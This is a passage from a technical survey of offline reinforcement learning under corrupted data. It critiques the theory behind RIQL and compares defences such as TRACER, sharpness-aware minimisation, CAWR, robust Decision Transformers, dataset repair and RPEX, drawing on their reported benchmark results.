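The noise must have a mean of zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ν, for some ν > 0. A larger ν means lighter tails, and ν = 1 means that the variance is finite. The lemma concludes that the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−min(ν/(1 + ν), 1/2)), up to a constant factor.

A hundred times more data cuts the bound by a factor of 10 when ν = 1 and by a factor of 4.6 when ν = 0.5.

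The paper states that the noise has zero mean given s, a and s'. Taken literally, this implies that clean data has no noise, because the reward is deterministic and V is fixed, so nothing is random once s' is known. Yang and colleagues presumably mean that the noise has zero mean given only s and a, which is the condition in the regression theorem they use.

The lemma's zero-mean assumption matters more than the heavy tails. If the noise averages out to zero and has finite variance, minimizing squared error also converges to the correct answer. The Huber loss then helps because a few extreme targets are less likely to distort an estimate from a limited sample. But the errors in false records usually don't average out to zero. The lemma therefore doesn't cover the random reward test, where the noise has a mean of −0.3r, or the adversarial dynamics test if it lowers 30% of the targets by 50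 points, which gives the noise a mean of −15.

### A threshold that has to grow

The lemma rests on a theorem by Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, about linear regression with heavy-tailed errors. In the notation used here, their theorem sets the Huber threshold to

δ = δ₀ · (N/t)^(max(1/(1 + ν), 1/2)),

where δ₀ is at least the scale of the noise and t determines the level of confidence. With a finite variance, the threshold grows in proportion to √N. For HalfCheetah's 202,000 transitions and t = 10, it would be at least 142 standard deviations of the noise. Yang and colleagues cite the theorem as requiring "a proper parameter δ" and do not mention that δ has to grow. In their experiments it never exceeds 3.

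With a fixed threshold, the lemma's conclusion can be false even when its assumption is true. The earlier action, which returns 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, meets the assumption, but at δ = 1 its Huber estimate stays at 0.11 however much data there is. The estimate reaches the true mean of 10 only when δ is at least 90. Sun and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold leaves a bias when the errors are asymmetric. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, likewise conclude that estimating a mean requires a threshold that depends on the sample size and the moments of the noise.

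A growing threshold would meet the theorem's condition but remove the protection against false records. If 30% of the targets are 50 points too low and the rest are correct, the estimate is off by only 0.43 at δ = 1, but once δ is large enough it is off by 15, as the ordinary mean is. The threshold must be large to estimate the mean of genuine heavy-tailed outcomes, but small to resist one-sided corruption. Sun and colleagues use "robustness" to refer to heavy tails, and they distinguish it from the older problem of a contaminated sample.

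The regression theorem also requires good coverage. To apply it, Yang and colleagues treat each state-action pair as a separate feature, so the data must contain every pair. The error bound is proportional to √d divided by the rarest pair's share of the data, where d is the number of pairs. That share is at most 1/d, so the constant hidden in the lemma grows at least as fast as d^1.5. For 1,000 pairs, the constant includes a factor of at least about 32,000.

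No theorem covers the ensemble quantile, the normalisation of observations or RIQL as a whole. Yang and colleagues give only a normal approximation to the quantile's expected value. The approximation assumes independent estimates, but RIQL's critics train on the same records and targets.

### Limits that apply to every algorithm

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* studies a much stronger adversary, who can inspect the clean dataset and replace any cN transitions with arbitrary ones. The paper mainly considers linear Markov decision processes, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. A finite problem is a special case with one feature per state-action pair. Episodes last H steps, and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

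Under these conditions, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of dHc on every problem, because an adversary can concentrate its changes on a state-action pair with few records. Among 100 pairs, at least one has no more than 1% of the records. If c is 0.1%, the adversary can falsify a tenth of that pair's records and raise its average reward by 0.1. Suppose the pair looks 0.05 better than an alternative. It may really be 0.05 better, or it may be 0.05 worse and the adversary has inflated it. The data look the same in both cases, so whichever action the algorithm chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of them.

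Once the number of state-action pairs, d, reaches 1/c, the adversary can replace all the records of the rarest pair. At the benchmark corruption rate of c = 0.3, four pairs are enough. The limit holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data. Unlike ordinary robust regression, offline reinforcement learning can't avoid this dependence on d, because it estimates many separate quantities from one dataset and an adversary can direct all its corruption at one of them.

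RIQL's good scores at c = 0.3 are consistent with this, because even the adversarial tests spread the false records at random across the dataset. Anyone worried about deliberate tampering therefore can't rely on those scores.

The paper also shows that, without full coverage, no algorithm can be both optimal on clean data and robust to corruption if the corruption rate is unknown. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of a choice between two actions. Action A occurs ten times and always has a reward of 1, while action B occurs 990 times with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. But an adversary who can alter 1% of the records could have changed all ten of A's rewards from 0 to 1, in which case B is better. An online agent could try A a few more times to check, but an offline algorithm has only the dataset. Any algorithm that finds the best action on every clean dataset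 must eventually choose A in such cases, so it loses 0.5 in average reward if A's records were altered.

IQL avoids this trap but gives up nearly all of the possible improvement. With β = 3, each of A's records gets about 4.5 times the weight of each of B's, but A has so few records that the policy chooses it only 4.3% of the time. This policy loses just 0.02 if the data are corrupt, but 0.48 if they are clean. RIQL behaves the same way here, since all ten records of A agree and neither the Huber loss nor disagreement between critics would flag them as suspicious. In this example, the protection comes entirely from imitating common behaviour.

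### What stronger guarantees require

Some theorems bound the loss at a constant corruption rate, including two in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Ye and colleagues improved one of that paper's bounds by giving uncertain records less weight. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) consider problems with more features than data. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) analyse online Q-learning with trimmed means.

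The table shows the corruption error that remains with unlimited data, leaving out constants and minor terms. In a finite problem, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data, and κ is the largest ratio between how often a good policy visits a pair and that pair's share of the data. k is the number of features that matter, and n is the number of episodes. For Maity and Mitra, c_r and c_n are the corruption rates for rewards and next states.

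| Guarantee | Corruption allowed | Coverage needed | Corruption level known? | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, full coverage | Any cN transitions | All feature directions | No | H³c/ξ |
| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, partial coverage | Any cN transitions | One good policy | Yes | H²d√(κc) |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | Rewards and next states, total ζ | All feature directions | Yes | dζ/n |
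| Tran and colleagues, partial coverage | Any cN trajectories | The best policy | Yes | H³√(kκc) |
| Maity and Mitra | Rewards and next states, at random times | Every state-action pair | Yes | Larger of c_n/(1 − γ)² and √c_r/(1 − γ) |

The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits r + V(s') with a regression method that tolerates arbitrary false records, then uses the result as the next target. The guarantees require such a method, and a Huber loss alone is not enough because it limits the effect of false targets but not of false inputs. With full coverage, the bound is informative only if c is no larger than ξ, which is at most 1/d. With partial coverage, the algorithm needs c to calculate a penalty that it subtracts from its value estimates. The remaining error then depends on √c instead of c,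 and √c is ten times larger than c when c = 1%.

#### Weighting records by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues reduce the influence of records that could do the most damage. For each record, they divide the squared error by

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/w),

where w is a constant and uᵢ is the record's uncertainty, the measure described earlier that is high for rare state-action pairs. The method therefore gives rare pairs less weight without having to know which records are false. Each uncertainty depends on the weights of all the other records. The algorithm therefore starts with equal weights and recalculates them until no σᵢ² more than doubles in one round, and Ye and colleagues prove that this approximation is good enough.

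With unweighted squared error, the uncertainty about the value function grows like √ζ. Setting w in proportion to 1/ζ removes this growth and gives the dζ/n error in the table, which matches a lower bound that applies even to algorithms that are given ζ. But a user with suspect data rarely knows ζ. Ye and colleagues suggest w proportional to 1/√n as a default, which preserves the clean-data rate only if ζ grows no faster than √n. In their experiments they tuned w instead, and they leave the case of an unknown corruption level open.

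In the theorem's setting, an adversary changes rewards and next states during data collection, so a false next state also affects the rest of the episode. The theorem does not cover states or actions altered later in a stored dataset.

The version for neural networks, UWMSG (uncertainty-weighted MSG), trains ten critics with separate targets. It sets σ² to the standard deviation of the critics' estimates or to 1, whichever is larger. UWMSG uses this to weight records in the critics' own loss, which RIQL does not do. The theorem does not cover this version, and its gains over MSG were uneven across the 12 settings tested on three tasks. On HalfCheetah with adversarial dynamics corruption, the average return was −87 with MSG and 4,144 with UWMSG, but on Walker2d with random dynamics corruption it was 2,123 with MSG and 2,279 with UWMSG. Two HalfCheetah settings account for 53% of the total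 gain in raw return.

#### Many features, few of them relevant

The bounds above grow with the number of features d, so they are useless when d exceeds the number of records. Tran and colleagues assume that only k of the features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner does not know which ones. If d is 10,000 and k is 10, replacing √d with √k makes this part of the bound about 32 times smaller.

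The usual backward method with a penalty for every state-action pair does not combine well with this assumption. Without knowing which features matter, the penalties become so large that the proof fails. The proposed actor-critic method instead alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and does not need a separate penalty for each pair.

The best bound relies on a regression method that must search through subsets of features, which is computationally intractable in general. A practical method has a squared error of order √c instead of c, or 0.1 instead of 0.01 at c = 1%.

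Tran and colleagues count corrupted trajectories, and a single false transition corrupts a whole trajectory. If each transition has a 0.1% chance of being false, about 63% of trajectories with 1,000 steps are corrupted. At the benchmark rate of 30%, practically every long trajectory is. Their guarantee therefore suits faults that ruin whole recordings, such as a badly calibrated robot, better than faults scattered across all recordings.

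#### Trimmed means and random faults

Maity and Mitra's corruption model is the closest to the standard tests. At each step, chance determines whether the recorded reward or next state is false, and the adversary chooses only the false value. The adversary therefore can't concentrate its changes on a rare state-action pair, so the dHc limit does not apply. The remaining error in their result does not depend on how rare any pair is or how extreme the false values are.

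The algorithm collects a batch of data before each update and groups it by state-action pair. It uses the rewards in half of each group to set a low and a high cut-off, then clips the rewards in the other half to that range and averages them. It clips the values of next states to a known limit. This method estimates a mean without the bias towards typical outcomes that a fixed Huber threshold causes, but clipping still leaves an error that depends on the corruption rate.

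The theorem applies only if the learner knows the corruption rates and a limit on the rewards' mean and variance, and the recorded state and action are correct. The trimming step also requires a reward corruption rate below about 8%, so the theorem does not cover the benchmark rate of 30%. The error for next states grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying this factor by a corruption rate of 1% gives 100, which is as large as the entire range of values when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

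Maity and Mitra's simulations used 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5, which makes the same factor only 4. When they replaced some rewards with −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning was highly vulnerable, while their method stayed close to the correct values. For a problem of that size with γ = 0.99, the theorem requires about 50 billion samples for 95% confidence, even if the data cover all 4,000 state-action pairs equally.

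## Other defences, and continued training online

The methods with guarantees need a known corruption rate, good coverage or far more data than most logs contain. The practical alternatives are heuristics, like RIQL, and differ in whether they change the critics' loss, the optimiser, the imitation step or the dataset itself. RIQL is weakest with false states and with several faults at once, so a replacement or supplement could help most in those cases.

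### Down-weighting records with uncertain returns

TRACER, the method in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, keeps RIQL's group of critics and weighted imitation. But each critic estimates the distribution of returns at many quantile levels, using the quantile Huber loss.

Three more networks reconstruct the action, the reward and the state, each from the other recorded elements and the estimated returns. TRACER then trains each critic to give a similar distribution whether it receives the recorded element or the reconstructed one. This part is "variational Bayesian" because the recorded elements serve as evidence about an unknown return distribution, and the networks approximate the distribution that fits the evidence. If a sensor recorded a false state, the action and reward still contain some information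 about the true one.

TRACER also weights each record by

w = 1/exp(H), where H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

is the entropy of the estimated return distribution p. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exp(H) is about 4.13σ, so doubling the spread halves the weight. (TRACER rescales the entropies in each batch, which changes the exact ratio.) In the published formulas, this weight applies only to the reconstruction losses. The loss on the bootstrapped target and the policy's imitation loss do not use it, so a doubtful record can still spread a false target or a false action.

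To check whether entropy identifies corrupted records, the experimenters drew 500 batches at regular points in training, each with 32 corrupted and 32 clean records. The share of batches in which the corrupted half had the higher average entropy tended to rise during training. But TRACER has to weight records individually, and averaging over 32 records makes a weak signal look strong. If corrupted records had entropy half a standard deviation higher on average, the corrupted half would have the higher average in about 98% of batches, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 64% of the time.

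The table gives averages over the three locomotion tasks with one element corrupted at c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

| Corrupted element | RIQL, random | TRACER, random | RIQL, adversarial | TRACER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 39.4 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Action | 72.7 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Reward | 70.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 57.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

TRACER's gains are all in the tests with false states or actions. It shows no gain with false rewards, and on HalfCheetah it scored slightly below RIQL in both reward tests. One reason may be that its critics take the recorded reward as an input. Unlike in RIQL, a false reward therefore directly affects the estimates that train the value network and set the imitation weights.

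Averaging over quantile levels could also undo the protection of the Huber loss. If 30% of similar records have a target of 100 and the rest have 0, then with a small Huber threshold, the estimates for levels above 0.7 will be near 100 and the others near 0. Their average is about 30, the same as the ordinary mean. TRACER still scored 56.5 with random next states, compared with 18.6 for IQL, so some other part of the method must compensate.

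The main evidence for TRACER comes from the tests that corrupt all four elements. It averaged 24.5 in these tests and RIQL averaged 20.3, so the reported 21.1% improvement is a gain of about four points over a low score. TRACER beat RIQL in all six settings, but given the reported standard errors, only two of the gaps are clearly larger than chance variation: random corruption on HalfCheetah (33.0 against 29.9) and adversarial corruption on Walker2d (17.2 against 9.2). Plain IQL scored 16.6 in that Walker2d setting.

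TRACER adds substantial computation because every update trains the three reconstruction networks and evaluates each critic three more times, once for each reconstructed element. This is worthwhile when several elements are probably corrupted and nobody can tell which. If only rewards or next states are suspect, RIQL performs as well with less computation.

### A flatter value function

Xu and Chen leave the losses of IQL and RIQL unchanged and replace the optimiser. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima instead. Each update has two steps:

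1. Compute the gradient of the loss L at the current parameters θ, and move uphill by a fixed distance ρ to θ' = θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ' and use it to update the original θ.

Near a minimum, the loss rises by about ½hρ² over a distance ρ, where h is the curvature. With ρ = 0.1, it rises by 0.5 if h is 100 and by 0.005 if h is 1. Minimising the loss at θ' therefore favours flatter minima.

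Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the value network. In their trials on HalfCheetah with random observation corruption, this gave the best average score, whereas applying it to the policy or the critics alone made RIQL worse. The value network is a sensible place for an extra defence because it supplies every bootstrapped target and RIQL doesn't cap its expectile loss. SAM doesn't add a cap either, so an extreme estimate still produces an extreme gradient in the second step.

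The table sets the results with SAM beside the averages for plain IQL and RIQL given earlier.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 34.7 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Mixed, random | 34.2 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| States, adversarial | 31.1 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Mixed, adversarial | 13.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

SAM raised IQL's score in all 12 settings but lowered RIQL's in four of them, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper under adversarial mixed corruption. The improvement is therefore consistent, as Xu and Chen describe it, only for IQL. With random errors, IQL with SAM scored higher on average than RIQL with or without SAM. It also needs none of RIQL's three hyperparameters, which makes it a strong candidate for noisy observations.

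Nearly half of IQL's total gain under adversarial corruption comes from one noisy result, mixed corruption on Hopper, where its score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9 across three seeds. The main tests don't include runs on clean data, so SAM might help IQL just as much there. Xu and Chen plotted the return around the trained policies and found a smoother surface with SAM, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that corruption had made the surface rough.

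SAM has its own setting, ρ, which is hard to tune, and a user without a clean environment has no obvious way to choose it. Xu and Chen used values from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the task, the algorithm and whether the corruption was random. In one set of their trials, the score peaked at 30.7 with ρ = 0.15, but their main result for the same algorithm, task and corruption used ρ = 1.0 and scored 33.7.

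SAM adds little computation. It needs two gradient calculations per update instead of one, but only for the value network. RIQL with five critics trains seven networks, so if each takes about the same time, SAM adds roughly 14% to training time. Neither set of main tests includes false next states, and SAM does not limit false targets. If next states may be false, SAM should supplement RIQL's Huber critics rather than replace them.

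### Changing the imitation step

RIQL uses a robust loss for its critics but not for its weighted imitation step, which Hu (2025) changes in *CAWR* (corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression). Hu uses "corruption" to mean poor exploration, where the data correctly record the actions and their results, but the actions were worse than the alternatives. This is different from the corruption that RIQL targets.

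CAWR makes two changes to IQL. The first replaces the squared action error with a loss that grows more slowly. Hu tests the absolute error, the Huber loss and two new functions, one of which, called Flat, has the form

f(x) = −log(c₂ exp(−c₁x²) + c₃) + c₄,

where x is the difference between the recorded action and the policy's output and the c's are positive constants, except that c₄ only shifts the curve. Far from zero its slope vanishes, so a very distant action has no pull at all. The second change is to draw the policy's training batches by advantage, so that good actions come up more often. The critic and value network still train on uniformly drawn records.

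The robust loss helps against false actions only while they have less than half of the imitation weight. Minimising the absolute error gives the weighted median, which is whichever action has more than half of the weight. Suppose 30% of the recorded actions in similar states are −0.8, the rest are 0.2, and all have equal weights. The squared error gives an output of −0.1, and the absolute error gives 0.2, which is right. But in the earlier example, where the false action of −0.8 had a high estimated value and 83% of the weight, the absolute error gives −0.8, which is worse than the squared error's −0.63.

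Resampling by advantage makes that failure more likely. One of Hu's versions draws each record with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), then multiplies its loss by the same factor, which acts like doubling β. In the same example, with β = 3, this raises the false action's share of the influence from 83% to 99%. The extra weight is desirable if an action's high value is genuine, but harmful if a false record produced it.

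Resampling appears to contribute most of the gain in the experiments. Hu used the medium, medium-expert and expert locomotion datasets without added corruption. On medium HalfCheetah data, changing from squared to absolute error raised the score only from 43.3 to 43.5, and adding resampling raised it to 45.9. On medium-expert HalfCheetah data, the same changes took the score from 62.6 to 59.1 and then to 93.3. The Flat loss was promising but erratic. On medium Hopper data, it scored 76.2 without resampling and between 30.1 and 96.0 with it, depending on how Hu set the sampling priorities.

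These scores are the highest each run had reached so far, not the score of the final policy. A user can identify the best policy in a run only by testing in the real environment, so the scores overstate what purely offline training would achieve. The comparison does not include RIQL. CAWR needs no additional networks, only a second batch per step and updated priorities, so it is a low-overhead option for a trusted log of mediocre behaviour, but its resampling is a risk if the log contains false records.

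### Sequence models and repaired datasets

The Decision Transformer, a sequence model that uses no bootstrapped targets, did better than RIQL when observations were randomly corrupted, even though it had no special defence. Xu and colleagues added three techniques to it to make the Robust Decision Transformer, which is meant for datasets that are both corrupted and small.

- **Embedding dropout** hides random parts of the network's internal representation of its inputs during training. The model then can't rely heavily on any one reading, so one false state does less harm.
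- **Gaussian-weighted learning** gives a record with prediction error x a weight proportional to exp(−kx²), where k is a constant. The pull of that record is then proportional to x · exp(−kx²). With k = 1, this is 0.37 at an error of 1 and 0.0004 at an error of 3. A Huber loss would let the second record keep its full capped pull.
- **Iterative data correction** replaces recorded values that lie far from the model's predictions with those predictions, and training continues on the altered dataset.

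Like RIQL's ensemble quantile, the last two techniques can penalise rare but correct records and miss consistent errors. Correction is also riskier than down-weighting, because an early wrong prediction becomes part of the data for later rounds.

A sequence model also needs complete trajectories in their original order, which a store of shuffled transitions doesn't provide. Without bootstrapping, it loses the ability to stitch together parts of different trajectories, which matters in tasks such as AntMaze.

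Dataset repair goes further by cleaning the data in a separate step before offline training. ADG, by Liu and colleagues, does this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step and so can move an implausible record towards the typical data. ADG uses one diffusion model to separate records that appear clean from those that appear corrupted, then trains a second on the clean records to repair the others. Any offline algorithm, including RIQL, can then train on the repaired dataset. Xu and Chen consider the approach promising but note that it adds a significant preprocessing step and computational overhead.

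Whether repair helps depends on how many records were false. Suppose repair reduces the average error of a false record from 1 to 0.3, but its detector's mistakes add an average error of 0.2 to the correct records.

| Share of false records | Average error before repair | Average error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In this example, repair makes a lightly corrupted dataset worse. A user can measure both kinds of error beforehand by adding realistic faults to a few hand-checked recordings and running the repair on a mixture of altered and unaltered records. Keeping the original dataset and training on both versions is also sensible.

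### A test on newer tasks

The random-action test in *Drift Q-Learning*, described earlier, used a cube task and a large maze from the newer OGBench benchmark. The paper's own method, DriftQL, did best in four of the six settings.

DriftQL's policy takes a state and random noise and produces several candidate actions, 32 by default. During training, each candidate moves towards the recorded action and away from the other candidates, which stops them from all becoming the same. A second loss term pushes the candidates towards actions that the critics score highly. The policy can therefore keep several good actions for one state, whereas RIQL's deterministic policy would output their average.

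The comparison doesn't include RIQL. On clean data, the IQL baseline scored 48 on the maze task and 85 on the cube task, compared with 95 and 93 for DriftQL. The discussion of the random-action test includes no result for IQL, so it doesn't show how IQL or RIQL would perform on that test.

It also tests a milder problem, because if the robot carried out the random actions, the recorded next states and rewards really followed from them, and the critics correctly learn that those actions were poor. DriftQL has no specific defence against false records. Its critics use an ordinary regression loss, their targets depend on the policy's own action, and the pull towards a recorded action grows with distance. On the clean medium-replay data for Walker2d it scored 58, whereas RIQL scored 78.2 on the same dataset with 30% of the next states falsified.

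DriftQL trains about as fast as comparable methods based on generative models and needs only one pass through its network to choose an action. Its balance between imitation and the critics' values needs tuning for each environment. DriftQL is an option when the data accurately records clumsy or varied behaviour, particularly in tasks that resemble OGBench's mazes, but it does not replace RIQL when the data is corrupted.

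### Why a heavy-tailed policy explores badly

All the methods so far use a fixed dataset. If the agent can also act in the real environment, it can continue training on new experience, which is called offline-to-online learning. He et al. studied what happens when the recording fault continues during this second stage.

They had found that corruption makes the learned policy heavy-tailed, and RIQL's policy more so than IQL's. Such a policy usually chooses sensible actions but occasionally an extreme one. The extreme actions hardly affect offline tests, where the policy acts deterministically, but an exploring agent samples from the whole distribution. If 1% of its actions are extreme, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about ten, and in Hopper a single one may make the robot fall.

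An agent also tries inferior actions during ordinary exploration, but the user controls how often. He and colleagues argue that corruption removes this control. In their example, an agent can move in eight directions on a small grid, and the reward is the negative distance to the goal. After training with noise on half of the states, IQL took longer routes while exploring.

### Choosing between an old policy and a new one

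Their method, RPEX (robust policy expansion), builds on policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the offline policy and trains a new policy beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses between the two actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the critic's value estimate for the proposed action and T is a temperature. The frozen policy preserves what the agent learned offline, while the new one can improve.

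RPEX adds a correction to each proposal's score:

score = exp(Q/T) + λ · (Q − V)/π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the proposing policy gives to the action. RPEX limits the fraction to values between −10,000 and 100. The main experiments use T = 1/3 and λ = 0.1. Dividing by a probability is called inverse-probability weighting. An action that is both worse than the state's reference value and improbable under its own policy gets a large penalty, since He and colleagues consider that combination a likely result of corruption. The cap of 100 keeps the bonus for good actions small.

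Suppose V is 1. The old policy proposes an action with Q = 0.5, and the new policy proposes one with Q = 1.2 and a density of 0.5. PEX would take the old policy's action 10.9% of the time. RPEX would take it 8.7% of the time if the action's density is 0.05, and 5.1% of the time if the density is 0.02.

At a density of 0.01, the old action's score is 4.48 − 5 = −0.52, which can't be a probability. The printed formula also stops having any effect when values are large. At Q = 20, exp(3Q) is about 10²⁶, and the correction can never exceed 1,000 in size. The derivation in the paper's appendix avoids both problems because it arrives at a different expression,

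exp(Q/T + λ(Q − V)/π(a|s)),

with the correction inside the exponential. This version is always positive, and it would reduce the chance of taking the old action to 0.08% in the last case. He and colleagues treat the two as the same, but they are not, so their proof doesn't cover the formula that they present as their method. Anyone who implements RPEX should check which version the released code uses and how it handles negative scores.

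### What continued training gained

He and colleagues trained RIQL offline with 30% of the records randomly corrupted, then continued training it online for a million steps. The agent acted in a clean environment, but each new record had a 50% chance of having the same element corrupted before it was stored. The table shows averages over the three locomotion tasks and five seeds.

| Corrupted element | RIQL before online training | RIQL, simply continued | RIQL with PEX | RPEX |
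|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

RPEX's reported gain over plain PEX is about 13.6%, though the averages in the table imply 12.9%. RPEX gained 37% over continued training with RIQL, which made the policy slightly worse on average.

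Part of RPEX's gain over PEX comes from a change in how the policy imitates actions. When states were corrupted, RPEX weighted each action by exp(−3(Q − V)²) instead of exp(β(Q − V)). This favours actions whose value Q is close to V and gives little weight to those far above it. In the earlier example of five actions, the best one would get 10% of the weight instead of 83%. He and colleagues found that this change alone helps considerably when states are corrupted. Excluding the three settings with corrupted states, RPEX's gain over PEX is 9.7%.

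Another experiment supports using the penalty. When He and colleagues removed it on Walker2d and kept only the bonus for good actions, the score fell from 92.2 to 62.1 with false next states and from 118.9 to 62.7 with false actions. The scores without the penalty also varied very widely between seeds.

Online training didn't make up for false states. Even RPEX ended slightly below the policy it started from, and the other two versions lost much more. A faulty state sensor should therefore be repaired before online training begins. RPEX also still needed a robust starting policy when next states remained false during online training. After a million new steps, it averaged 63.9 when built on RIQL, which uses Huber critics, and 18.3 when built on plain IQL.

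Some advice from offline training also changes when training continues online. On Hopper, a deterministic policy did worse than a stochastic one because it explores only by adding small noise to its actions. Normalising the observations still helped. More updates per new record improved performance when actions were false but slightly lowered it overall.

The main drawback is the amount of online experience required. A million steps is between 2.5 and 5 times the size of the original datasets, and a policy trained on corrupted records has to explore throughout. That is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable when treating a patient or driving a car. RPEX also needs exact action probabilities, which some generative policies can't provide.

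### Matching a method to the fault

The table lists a suggested starting point for each suspected fault. "Strong" evidence means large gains in more than one set of independent runs. "Moderate" means a clear gain in one set, or smaller gains in several. "Weak" means a small or uneven gain, or a test that only partly matches the fault.

| Suspected fault | Data available | Method to try first | Strength of the evidence |
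|---|---|---|---|
| False next states | Separate transitions | RIQL | Strong on Walker2d and Hopper medium-replay data, weak elsewhere |
| False rewards | Separate transitions | RIQL; TRACER adds nothing | Moderate |
| Random errors in states | Complete trajectories | Decision Transformer or its robust version | Moderate for the plain version |
| Random errors in states | Separate transitions | IQL with SAM | Moderate, from three seeds |
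| Random errors in actions | Separate transitions | IQL or RIQL | Moderate that both cope, weak that RIQL is better |
| One-sided errors in actions | A few checked recordings | Correct the offset, then RIQL | Moderate for RIQL at ε = 1; it fails at ε = 2 |
| Several faults at once | Separate transitions | TRACER, with RIQL for comparison | Weak: about four points, at low scores |
| Many false records | Some checked recordings | Repair the dataset, then RIQL | Uncertain until a trial on known faults |
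| True records of poor behaviour | Any trusted log | CAWR or DriftQL | Moderate on standard benchmarks, with no comparison to RIQL |
| False actions or rewards | Dataset and safe online trials | RIQL, then RPEX | Moderate, from one paper |
| False states, sensor still faulty | Dataset and safe online trials | Repair the sensor before training online | Moderate: no method improved on its offline policy on average when built on RIQL |
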